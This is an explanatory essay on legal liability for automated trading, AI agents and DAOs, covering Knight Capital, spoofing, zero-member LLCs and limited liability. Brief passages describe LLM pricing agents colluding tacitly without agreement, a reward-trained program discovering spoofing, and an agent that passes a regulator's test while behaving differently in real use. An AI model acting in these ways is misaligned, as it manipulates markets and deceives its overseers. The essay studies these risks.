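4. When trading opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders long after the customers had what they wanted.
5. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

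Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, and it would have to buy back most of the shares it had sold. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

Knight had missed several chances to prevent this. From about 8 a.m. its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody treated them as alerts. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected the limit to the software that sent the orders.

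Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Within days of that loss, the firm needed a rescue from outside investors, and the next year it merged with a competitor.

Knight's case suggests that liability alone may not make companies careful. Knight stood to bear the whole loss itself, and it had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the new code could have prevented the later disaster.

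### The broker at the gate

Rule 15c3-5, which Knight broke, dates from 2010. Only brokers and other members can send orders to an exchange, but some brokers had been lending their identifiers to customers such as hedge funds, whose programs traded with no checks. Traders called this "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculates that a faulty program with such access, sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would produce 120,000 orders worth $720 million if the fault went unnoticed for two minutes.

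A broker was already legally responsible for everything traded under its identifier. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* added a duty to stop bad orders before they reach the exchange. It requires controls that reject an order if it would exceed a credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker can't rely on a hedge fund's promise that its program is safe. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

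These requirements apply regardless of who wrote the program or why it failed. The SEC had to show only that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that anyone there meant to flood the market. It also counted the chief executive's certificate as a violation because of a drafting error, though it accepted that the error was unintentional.

Article 17 of MiFID II, the European Union's main securities trading law, imposes matching duties. Its text, in *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to test and monitor its systems, set trading limits, tell its regulator what it is doing and keep records. If the firm lets clients trade directly through its connection, it is responsible for their compliance too. A more detailed regulation, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a shut-off switch that can immediately cancel all the firm's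 unexecuted orders. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client was behind each order. The switch can't undo completed trades, so it would have limited Knight's loss only if somebody had pressed it early.

The EU's markets regulator explained how it reads these duties for newer software in ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing isn't binding, but it deals with several problems that tort law handles badly:

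- A firm that rents its algorithm from someone else remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying. It must be able to switch the algorithm off without the provider's consent.
- Retraining a machine-learning component can count as a material change, which requires new tests. Many small adjustments can add up to one.
- A trader must not be able to override a hard limit, or get round it by splitting an order into pieces. The firm has to compare the total of the pieces with the original order, which is the check that Power Peg had lost.

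If these rules applied to the case of the manufacturer's broken part, the manufacturer alone would be responsible to the regulator for its buying agent, and would have to settle with the agent vendor and the model developer by contract. It would also have had to retest the agent whenever the developer changed the model, so a record of the version in use would probably exist. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which is much harder with a language model than with Knight's router.

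These are duties to a regulator, though, and compensation is a separate matter. Knight's orders moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and some other traders got worse prices as a result, but Rule 15c3-5 has no provision for compensating them.

In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to trade shares. An agent can use only the money in a separate account, and the customer can watch its trades and disconnect it. In its terms, Robinhood puts all the risk on the customer and says it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress asked the SEC whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's duties, and what liability the agent's developer bears.

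Under the market access rule, at least, it seems fairly clear that the broker that sends an order to the exchange must apply the limits, and that a contract with the customer can't change what the broker owes the regulator. But the rule limits risks to the broker and the market, so an agent might lose a customer's savings through a series of small, foolish trades without ever reaching a limit.

### Cancelling trades that are obviously wrong

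When bad orders still get through, exchanges can cancel the resulting trades. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, some shares briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges cancelled trades priced more than 60% away from the earlier price, a threshold they chose after the event. They then wrote numerical rules so that traders would know in advance which trades could be cancelled.

Under those rules, a broker on either side of a trade could ask for a review, normally within 30 minutes. An official compared the price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the error. For a share worth between $25 and $50, a difference of 5% was enough to cancel the trade. So if a share last traded at $40 and a program sold it for $30, the exchange could cancel the sale.

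Unlike the judges in *Quoine v B2C2*, the official didn't have to consider what either side knew. Exchange members have agreed to the rulebook in advance, and a price 250 times the market rate would immediately fail its test.

Under the same rules, a firm may have to keep trades it made by mistake. When an error affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold for cancellation rose to 30%, because cancelling thousands of trades harms people who have already relied on them. The New York Stock Exchange so cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to keep the rest. Since 2013, price bands have prevented most trades far from a share's recent average price, and in 2022 the exchanges reduced cancellations where the bands already provide protection.

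### Finding an intention in a program's settings

Controls and cancellations do not depend on anyone's intent, but market manipulation does. The case of Michael Coscia shows how prosecutors have proved manipulation against a trader who left the trading to software.

Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. In 2011 he used two programs that worked roughly as follows. To sell at a good price, a program placed a small sell order slightly above the market price, then several large buy orders. Other traders saw the apparent demand and raised their prices, and someone filled the small order. The program then cancelled the large orders and reversed the process to buy back at a lower price. Midpage's *United States v. Michael Coscia* reports that the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders in about ten weeks and made a profit of about $1.4 million.

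The American statute quoted in Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader* forbids what traders call spoofing, which is "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Honest traders routinely cancel orders when prices move, so the crime depends entirely on what the trader intended when placing the order.

According to the National Law Review's *7th Circuit Affirms 1st Conviction Spoofing*, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange resulted in trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. This record hurt Coscia's defence, but the testimony of Jeremiah Park, who wrote the trading programs, was more damaging. Park said Coscia had asked for something that would act "[l]ike a decoy", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017).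 The programs' settings matched the request, since they cancelled the large orders after a set time or as soon as anyone began to accept them. A jury convicted Coscia, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

Suppose instead that a trading firm trains a program by trial and error, rewarding it only for profit. The program might discover that placing large orders and then cancelling them moves prices in its favour. Nobody asked for a decoy, so no programmer could testify to such a request, as Jeremiah Park did in Coscia's case. The firm's instructions mention only profit, and the strategy is spread over millions of numerical weights, none of which plainly means "cancel before anyone accepts". Prosecutors would still have the trading record, which might look just like Coscia's, but they would have to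 rely on it without the other evidence of what a person wanted. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, raises the same problem after the OpenAI intrusion and asks whether anything can substitute for guilty knowledge when no person is behind a financial crime.

Licensed firms are easier to hold responsible than other deployers. Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to send immediate trade reports to its surveillance staff, so it can't avoid guilty knowledge by leaving its agent unwatched. Once those staff have seen the pattern and left the program running, a prosecutor can point to a person with intent. A regulator can also punish the firm for weak controls rather than for manipulation. Article 17 supports this, since it requires controls that keep a firm's systems from being used for market abuse. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has warned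 that a badly designed reward could lead an AI agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets, so a firm would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The penalty for weak controls would probably be a fine rather than prison, which seems right if nobody intended the manipulation.

### High prices without an agreement

Competition law has a similar difficulty with agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbid competitors to agree on prices. Both allow a company to charge a high price because it expects its competitors to do the same, as long as it decides alone. If people agree to fix prices, the agreement is illegal even when software carries it out. In 2015 David Topkins, an online poster seller, pleaded guilty to fixing prices after he and his competitors agreed to coordinate them with pricing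 software.

Two pricing agents might reach the same result without any agreement. Suppose two suppliers each earn $100,000 a month at a high price and would each earn $60,000 at a competitive one. A supplier that undercuts the other earns $150,000 a month until the other responds. If the response takes a month, undercutting brings in an extra $50,000 before it starts to cost $40,000 a month. If the other supplier's agent responds within a day, undercutting brings in only about $1,700 extra and then costs about $1,300 a day, which wipes out the gain within two days. Software that quickly detects and matches price cuts therefore makes them less worthwhile, even when each program is designed only to increase its owner's profit.

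Economists first found this behaviour in simple learning programs, which needed long training and could be exploited by a competitor. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment on whether language models avoid those limitations. In that experiment, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and could leave itself notes, but it couldn't communicate with the other. For a product that costs $1 to make, the competitive price in this kind of market is about $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually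 brings more sales.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) suggests that this wasn't peculiar to one model. Lee and Park tested nine models in markets of two and three firms, and some kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model's written reasoning accurately described its intention to cooperate. The model whose written reasoning best matched how it set prices also kept them too high, so a regulator can't rely on reading an agent's written reasoning.

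These experiments still use laboratory markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) uses a more realistic mixture of four models from four providers, each making 44,000 pricing decisions, but all four get the same prompt and each is the cheapest model its provider sells. Real firms differ in their costs, information and instructions, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that such differences can disrupt the pattern of high prices. The experiments are good evidence that language models can keep prices high without an agreement, but we can't infer much from them about how often this happens in real markets.

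Courts and legislatures have mostly dealt with competitors that use the same pricing software. The US Justice Department sued RealPage because its software used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. In a November 2025 settlement, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data for this purpose and to train its models only on data at least a year old. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip were not liable merely for licensing the same pricing software. The customers suing them no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the software didn't share one hotel's confidential data with another.

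California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it unlawful to use a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting its prices. Claims are also easier to start, because a claimant no longer has to plead facts that tend to exclude independent decisions. The definition covers software that two or more people use and that takes in competitors' data. Two suppliers whose pricing agents run on the same language model might fall within it, but a claimant would still have to show an agreement or coercion. New York went further for housing in late 2025, with a law that treats a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if it knowingly or recklessly sets rents using software that coordinates landlords' data.

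None of these laws clearly covers suppliers that each run their own agent on public prices. If those agents keep the price of parts at $4 when competition would have lowered it to $3.50, the manufacturer overpays by $5,000 on 10,000 parts and probably has no claim against anyone. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing programs with certain properties, which regulators could look for by testing the programs. The idea is attractive because nobody can test a human manager that way. But if a single sentence in the instructions changes the prices, an agent could pass the regulator's test and behave differently with its owner's real prompt.

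### What carries over to open agent commerce

The most useful lesson from Knight is that a limit has to be in software that the agent can't override and that stands between the agent and the deal. Such limits are inexpensive, and AP2 mandates and prefunded wallets already work this way. Exchanges also reject prices that are too low, and the supplier could have prevented the 4-cent quote with a few lines of code that refused to sign any offer below $3. Without a new law, companies can also retest an agent after each model update, record the version, and have a second person check changes.

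A shut-off switch works less well for these agents. The manufacturer can empty the wallet or revoke the agent's keys, but it can't withdraw promises that other companies have already accepted. Cancellation rules are even harder to apply, because they rely on an exchange having a reference price from moments earlier, members who have all signed the same rulebook, and an official with the power to cancel. A marketplace for agents could copy these arrangements for standard goods such as computing time. But metal parts made to order have no last traded price, and no official can reverse an x402 payment.

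Open agent commerce mainly lacks an equivalent of the broker. A broker has a licence it can lose, holds capital that regulators require, and has checked its customers' identities, and nobody can trade on the exchange without going through one. Banks and card networks play a fairly similar role in card payments. On x402 the nearest equivalent is the facilitator, which could in principle refuse payments that break a limit. But a seller that dislikes one facilitator's checks can choose another or confirm payments itself. Proposals to register agents would have to create a check that operators can't easily bypass, and the freight agent's owner has a strong incentive to bypass it.

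## Companies run by software and the limits of limited liability

The owner of the freight agent could keep the manufacturer's $5,000 without hiding, by forming a company, putting the agent and its wallet into it, and leaving almost no money there. The manufacturer would then know whom to sue, and could win, but might never collect.

A company can sue in its own name, and it has its own property, separate from its owners', from which its debts can be paid. Limited liability means the owners can lose no more than they put in. As the Future of Life Institute explains, claimants can't reach a shareholder's personal assets unless the shareholder engaged in "unusual misconduct". The usual justification is that limited liability encourages investment, since few people would buy shares in a railway if they could lose their homes because of a crash.

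Limited liability is easier to accept because people normally run companies. Directors and officers owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and they can go to prison for crimes they commit on its behalf. If an AI agent makes the decisions, the owners may keep their limited liability while nobody in charge faces personal penalties.

### A company with no human member

A limited liability company (LLC) is a popular form for small American businesses. Its owners are called members, and a private document, the operating agreement, sets out how they run it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that existing statutes let software control an LLC that has no human members at all. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, imagines a program that owns a network of vending machines and pays people in bitcoin to restock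 them. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC is a legal person, and the program now decides what the LLC buys and signs. The program itself still isn't a legal person, and Bayern isn't proposing to make it one.

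The fourth step is the controversial one. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change, because it isn't on the act's list of rules that founders can't change.

If a court disagreed, the founder could form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that neither had a human member. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 votes for any decision, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. The remaining 980 members would never have enough votes to overrule the program.

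Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a less drastic version, in which an AI would be the managing member of a Wyoming LLC set up for a DAO, a group that makes decisions by voting on a blockchain.

### How a court might read the statutes

Bayern's main critic, Matthew Scherer, doubts in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would tolerate such a company. By Bayern's account, much of Scherer's argument rests on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company stops being an LLC once its last member leaves. Bayern answers that the definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the same statute provides for LLCs temporarily without members. Virginia even allows an LLC to start without members and sets no default time limit.

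Those provisions support Bayern's argument less than he suggests. They let lawyers form companies in advance for future clients, or give heirs time to take over a family business, so a judge could accept a temporary gap between human members and still reject a permanent one. The paired LLCs are harder to challenge because each has the member the statute requires. Bayern thinks Scherer accepts that this version would work in practice.

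Even after it dissolves, an LLC has to collect what it is owed and pay its debts, which can take years, and it can sue and be sued in the meantime. Bayern thinks the program could manage this stage too, but that seems optimistic, since a court can appoint a person to do it. A claimant who wants money may not care whether the company has dissolved, because dissolution doesn't cancel the debt.

Bayern also points out that judges would probably face the question late. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and by the time the neighbours discover the arrangement and sue, the house is worth $390,000. It isn't clear what the neighbours have lost, or who should get the house if they win. No court appears to have ruled on a company like this. American courts generally decide who runs a company under the law of the state where it was formed, so Bayern needs only one state to accept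 his reading.

### The human director

Ordinary corporations have seemed less open to control by software than LLCs because they have boards. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* assumes that current business law requires corporate managers to be natural persons, meaning humans. Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, tested this in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) reports forming BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that BA 230 LLC would manage it in place of a board. The state accepted the filing. That is weak evidence of what a judge would decide, but it suggests that the filing office wouldn't block similar attempts.

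LoPucki then compared eight jurisdictions outside the United States. All required a company to have an owner from the start, though the owner could be another company. The Cayman Islands and the Emirati free zone of Ras Al Khaimah had company types that needed no human manager. Britain, Germany and Switzerland required at least one human director, China a director and a supervisor, Japan a human representative, and India two human partners. LoPucki argues that, except in Switzerland and China, software could hire these people and tell them what to do. In Britain, two companies serving as directors could outvote the human director.

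This probably understates the risk to the human director. British directors have a duty to exercise independent judgment, even if they were hired only to sign papers. If the company fails, the liquidator, who collects its assets for the creditors, can sue directors who let it keep running up debts when insolvency was unavoidable. A human director therefore gives claimants another person to pursue, although someone who agreed to sign anything for a small fee may not have much money either.

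### What a company adds to a program

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company that software controls without human participation, and he expects such companies to do best in crime. A program on its own might extort a ransom in bitcoin, but it couldn't easily rent a warehouse, open a bank account or sue a customer who didn't pay. Controlling a company would give it a legal identity with which to do all three.

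Bayern and LoPucki disagree about how much this matters. Bayern's answer, as LoPucki reports it, is that a program can already do these things with the help of one willing human. LoPucki replies that the human is a restraint. Police can arrest a human, friends can shame one, and most people would stop somewhere short of what a program might do. A program is also much easier to copy, and forming another company for the copy can cost as little as $70. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. If one of these entities had a copy in each, it could expect one copy to survive. (The chance that all ten bans pass is only about 35%.)

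LoPucki was writing about companies that were still hypothetical, and his claim that human survival may depend on fixing company law goes well beyond his evidence. His argument about deterrence is more convincing, and it applies to ordinary business as well as to crime. If no human in charge of a company cares about anything beyond its assets, a fine or damages award can threaten only those assets.

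Arbel and co-authors (2026) are more hopeful about companies run by AI agents but owned by humans, which they call A-corps. An A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its agents need. They argue that the agents would therefore share control only with others that have the same goals, and that the company would respond rationally to the threat of liability. Human ownership addresses LoPucki's complaint that nobody can tell who is behind the company. But a rational company responds only to losses it would bear, and an A-corp with few assets can't lose much.

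### Finding the owner

Owners can also be hard to find. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. In an earlier test, one of the researchers, J.C. Sharman, obtained a Nevada corporation without his name on any of the incorporation papers. He then opened an online account for it at one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

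Governments have agreed on a remedy called beneficial-ownership reporting, which requires a company to tell the government which humans ultimately own or control it. LoPucki was pessimistic about this in 2018, citing an estimate that an earlier American bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress did pass a similar law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021, and its reporting duty took effect for most small American companies in January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. The duty now applies only to foreign companies registered to do business there, so LoPucki's pessimism looks largely justified.

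Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Since November 2025, new directors and major owners have had to verify their identities with the companies registry. EU member states also keep ownership registers, but in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened them to the general public.

Even a working register might not help the manufacturer. The American reports were confidential and mainly for law enforcement, so a private claimant couldn't have looked up the freight company's owner. A pair of LLCs that own each other also has no human owner to report. However, the 2024 rules required new companies to name whoever filed their formation papers, which would at least have given investigators somewhere to start.

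### Making the owner pay

A claimant who finds the owner still has to overcome limited liability. Courts sometimes hold owners personally liable for a company's debts, which is called piercing the corporate veil. American courts usually require proof that the owner treated the company's money as personal money or otherwise ignored the separation between owner and company, and that respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice. Leaving a company with too little money counts against the owner but is rarely enough by itself.

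The classic example is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966 after a taxi ran over a pedestrian. According to the complaint, William Carlton owned shares in ten companies, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. The court held that this arrangement didn't make Carlton personally liable. The judges said that showing the ten companies were really one business could have let the pedestrian collect from the other companies' property, but not from Carlton's own.

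An owner who puts each AI agent in a separate company would be doing much the same thing. *Walkovszky* suggests that veil piercing will often fail if the owner keeps separate accounts and obeys whatever capital rules apply. Veil piercing has no obvious target when an LLC has no members, because there is no owner to hold liable.

The founder may still be liable for their own carelessness. Bayern stresses that an LLC protects its members from liability as members, but not from liability for their own torts. Someone who designs and releases an unreasonably dangerous agent can't escape a negligence claim by forming an LLC first. LoPucki thinks founders could reduce their exposure by giving up control at launch, and could even use another company as the founder and then dissolve it. Bayern seems right about the law, but LoPucki's method would make it much harder for a victim to find the person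 who was careless.

### When care isn't worth buying

Even if everyone knows who owns a company, limited liability can make it rational for the company to take too little care. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and spending $50,000 on checks would cut that to 0.2%. The checks would reduce the expected harm from $100,000 a year to $20,000. That $80,000 reduction is more than the checks cost, so they are worth buying.

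A company with only $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million. The checks cut its expected loss from $10,000 to $2,000, a saving of $8,000, so it won't spend $50,000 on them. For a company with assets of A, up to $10 million, the checks reduce its expected loss by (1% − 0.2%) × A, which equals their $50,000 cost when A is $6.25 million.

| Company's assets | Expected loss without checks | Expected loss with checks | Saving | Worth $50,000 to the company? |
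|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | No |
| $5 million | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | No |
| $6.25 million | $62,500 | $12,500 | $50,000 | Breaks even |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | Yes |

These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so the checks would save the company its entire expected loss. The break-even point falls to $5 million, which is still far more than the $1 million company has.

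The calculation also leaves out some reasons for being careful. A profitable company may take precautions to protect its future earnings, and its customers or lenders may insist on them. Those pressures are weak for a new company that its owner can easily replace.

### Ten companies instead of one

A legislature could require companies that run AI agents to hold more money. In *Personhood for AI Entities* (November 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this won't work if the rule is applied to each company separately. Solum (2026) reproduces the paper's abstract in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Zucca treats personhood for AI systems as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, and asks when it is compatible with efficient care, meaning taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

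His first assumption is that new entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them. To see how much this matters, suppose an owner has $10 million and ten of the agents described above, and ignore the small chance of two accidents in one year. If one company holds everything, a single accident could take the full $10 million, so the company spends $500,000 a year on checks for all ten agents and expects to pay another $200,000 a year in damages.

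If the owner instead forms ten companies, each with one agent and $1 million, none of them buys the checks. Together they expect to pay $100,000 a year in damages, so the owner saves $600,000 a year, minus filing fees. Expected harm rises from $200,000 to $1 million a year, and victims bear $900,000 of it.

Zucca finds that the owner doesn't have to split the business this finely, because even entities of a few units keep most of the liability shield. In the example, five companies with two agents and $2 million each would leave victims bearing 80% of the harm, compared with 90% for ten companies. Even with just two companies holding $5 million each, the checks would not be worth buying.

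Whether a capital rule discourages splitting depends on how the legislature writes it. A rule that requires $1 million per agent does not, because the total stays at $10 million however many companies there are. A flat minimum of $6.25 million per company would, since ten companies would need $62.5 million and the owner would be better off with one. But that minimum would also shut out nearly every small business that wants to use an agent, so legislatures would probably choose a lower one or scale it to the size of the business, and Zucca's result holds for those rules.

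He proposes pooling liability across all entities under common control. In the example, a victim of any of the ten companies could claim against the full $10 million, and the checks would again be worth buying. This resembles the claim against the whole taxi fleet that the court distinguished in *Walkovszky*, except that the victim wouldn't have to prove any abuse.

### When every agent has the same flaw

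Zucca's second assumption is that many entities run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail at once. Counting one owner's companies together doesn't solve this, because the companies that fail may belong to different owners.

Suppose 1,000 unrelated companies each have one agent and $1 million. If each agent has its own 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, there will be about ten accidents a year, costing $100 million. The companies could cover this by each paying $100,000 a year into a common pool, with a moderate reserve for bad years. If the accidents instead come from a single flaw in the model, with a 1% chance each year of making every agent fail, the average annual harm is the same, but it comes as one loss of $10 billion. The companies have only $1 billion between them, and the pool would need a century of payments to cover the loss.

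Zucca's conclusion doesn't depend on the extreme assumption that every agent fails. Deployers give their agents different instructions and limits, so a flaw might affect only some of them. But even if only 300 agents failed, the harm would be $3 billion, the companies responsible would have $300 million, and the pool would still run out.

Only the developer can fix the model, but Zucca says current liability rules make developers bear just a small fraction of the harm that defects in their models cause. He compares this to securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells the risk to investors. The developer is like the bank, except that the risk falls on victims, who didn't choose it and can't price it. Regulators require the seller in a securitisation to keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca finds that the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers can't pay,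 and the whole harm if nobody can observe its safety work. He notes that the 5% rule has a different purpose, but uses it to show how far existing practice is from what he thinks is necessary.

A smaller share than Zucca's figure is enough to get a developer to take cheap precautions. If the developer could cut the chance of the $10 billion failure from 1% to 0.2% for $20 million a year, it would prevent $80 million of expected harm. A developer that bore 5% of the harm would save only $4 million and wouldn't do it, but one that bore 25% would break even. If the same improvement cost $70 million, it would still be worth making, but the developer would have to bear 87.5% of the harm to break even. Zucca's figure is the share needed for a developer to take every precaution worth taking.

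Capital rules for developers could also fail if they were modelled on the rule for European insurers. Those insurers have to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability, meaning all but the worst year in 200. Zucca warns that a rule like this can give almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures. If the $10 billion failure has a 0.4% chance each year, the rule requires no capital for it, because the chance is below 0.5%. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would prevent $30 million of expected harm a year without changing how much capital the developer has to hold. The rule would reward a developer for cutting a 1% chance to below 0.5%, but not for going further.

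Zucca would therefore make developers liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would judge the rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. This approach suits a large company that rents out access to its model, but it suits a small laboratory that publishes a model for anyone to download much less well, because the laboratory may have little capital and no way of knowing who uses the model.

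Combining the liability of several companies also becomes difficult if Bayern's companies are possible. LoPucki notes that a court has a basis for disregarding the boundaries between companies when one human controls them. But if there are ten pairs of LLCs, with the two in each pair owning each other and each pair running its own copy of the same program, no human controls them all. A court could treat the shared program as common control, but by that reasoning it might also combine the 1,000 unrelated businesses that rent the same model.

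## What happened when courts met DAOs

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members pool funds and vote on a blockchain. Its founders often don't register it with a state, though Bayern's companies must register, and software that no company owns may hold its money. Since 2022, American judges have had to decide who is legally responsible for such groups. Their rulings are probably the closest precedent for money that an AI agent controls.

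### How a DAO holds and spends money

A DAO runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that act automatically when someone sends them the right instruction. Smart contracts hold the common funds, known as the treasury. The DAO also issues governance tokens, which people can buy and sell and which carry votes. Spending usually works like this:

1. A token holder posts a proposal, for example to pay a developer $50,000.
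2. Other holders vote, normally with one vote per token.
3. If the proposal gets enough votes, a smart contract makes the payment, or the people who hold its administrator keys do.

Some DAOs are large businesses. Lido, which three people founded in 2020, collects customers' ether and "stakes" it, putting it up as collateral with the operators who confirm transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Lido keeps 5% of the rewards. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised a complaint alleging that Lido had more than $30 billion staked, an income of about $50 million a year and a staff of more than 70.

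Some founders chose this structure to avoid regulators. Kyle Kistner and Tom Bean ran bZx, a platform for lending cryptocurrency and trading with borrowed money, through an ordinary limited liability company. In August 2021 they handed the platform, which then held $80 million, to a DAO and dissolved the company. Kistner had explained on a public call that when regulators came, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023).

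The plan had some logic. A regulator can fine a company or give orders to its directors, but a DAO may have no directors or address, and most of its members appear only as wallets. However, owners get limited liability by registering a company. By replacing the company with a DAO, Kistner and Bean made the people who ran the business personally liable for its debts.

### A stolen key at bZx

On 5 November 2021 a bZx developer opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email. Software hidden in the document gave a thief the developer's private key, which controlled all the customers' money on two of the three blockchains bZx used. The thief took about $55 million. The DAO voted for a compensation plan that included "debt tokens", which it would gradually buy back. According to the complaint, full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen customers, who had lost $1.7 million between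 them, sued for negligence.

In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns let much of the bZx case proceed. Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, whether or not they intend to. The bZx token holders could propose and vote on spending, including paying the treasury out to themselves. Burns held that the complaint plausibly alleged a partnership among all token holders.

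Each partner in a general partnership is liable for all of its debts. So someone with $100 of tokens could in principle have to pay all $1.7 million, then try to recover a share from partners known only by their wallet addresses. The defendants called this a radical expansion of partnership law. Burns disagreed, because the founders had chosen not to register the DAO as a company with limited liability, and Kistner had explained why.

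Burns also found that the customers could sue for purely financial losses, which California courts usually don't allow in negligence cases. The platform existed to serve these customers, its creators had told them not to worry about theft, and thieves had already hacked it three times in 2020.

Under the partnership theory, a customer who held even a few tokens would also be a partner, and therefore liable for everyone else's losses. Burns postponed this question because the complaint didn't clearly show that any of the nineteen plaintiffs held tokens. Kistner and two investment firms remained as defendants, though the firms denied ever holding tokens. Burns dismissed Bean from the case because the complaint showed too few links between him and California.

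All this settled only that the claim could go ahead. No court appears to have decided since then whether the bZx partnership really existed.

### Papers served through a chat box

The bZx DAO later became Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO, alleging that it ran an illegal trading platform. The same day, the CFTC settled with the founders and their old company for $250,000, as Blockworks reported.

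A lawsuit can't normally proceed until the defendant has received the papers, and Ooki DAO had no office. Judge William Orrick let the CFTC submit them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and post a notice in its online forum. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, argued that this wasn't sufficient, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023). Orrick then ordered the CFTC to serve the founders in person as well, because they were identifiable token holders, the National Law Review reported. On 20 December he ruled that the DAO had been properly served (Morgan Lewis, *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box*, 2022).

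Nobody appeared for the DAO, so the CFTC asked for a default judgment, in which the court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. Orrick granted it in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). The statute applies to any "person", a term that includes associations, and he held that the DAO was an unincorporated association. He found that the DAO had enough connection with the United States because holders had voted and the founders had promoted the platform there.

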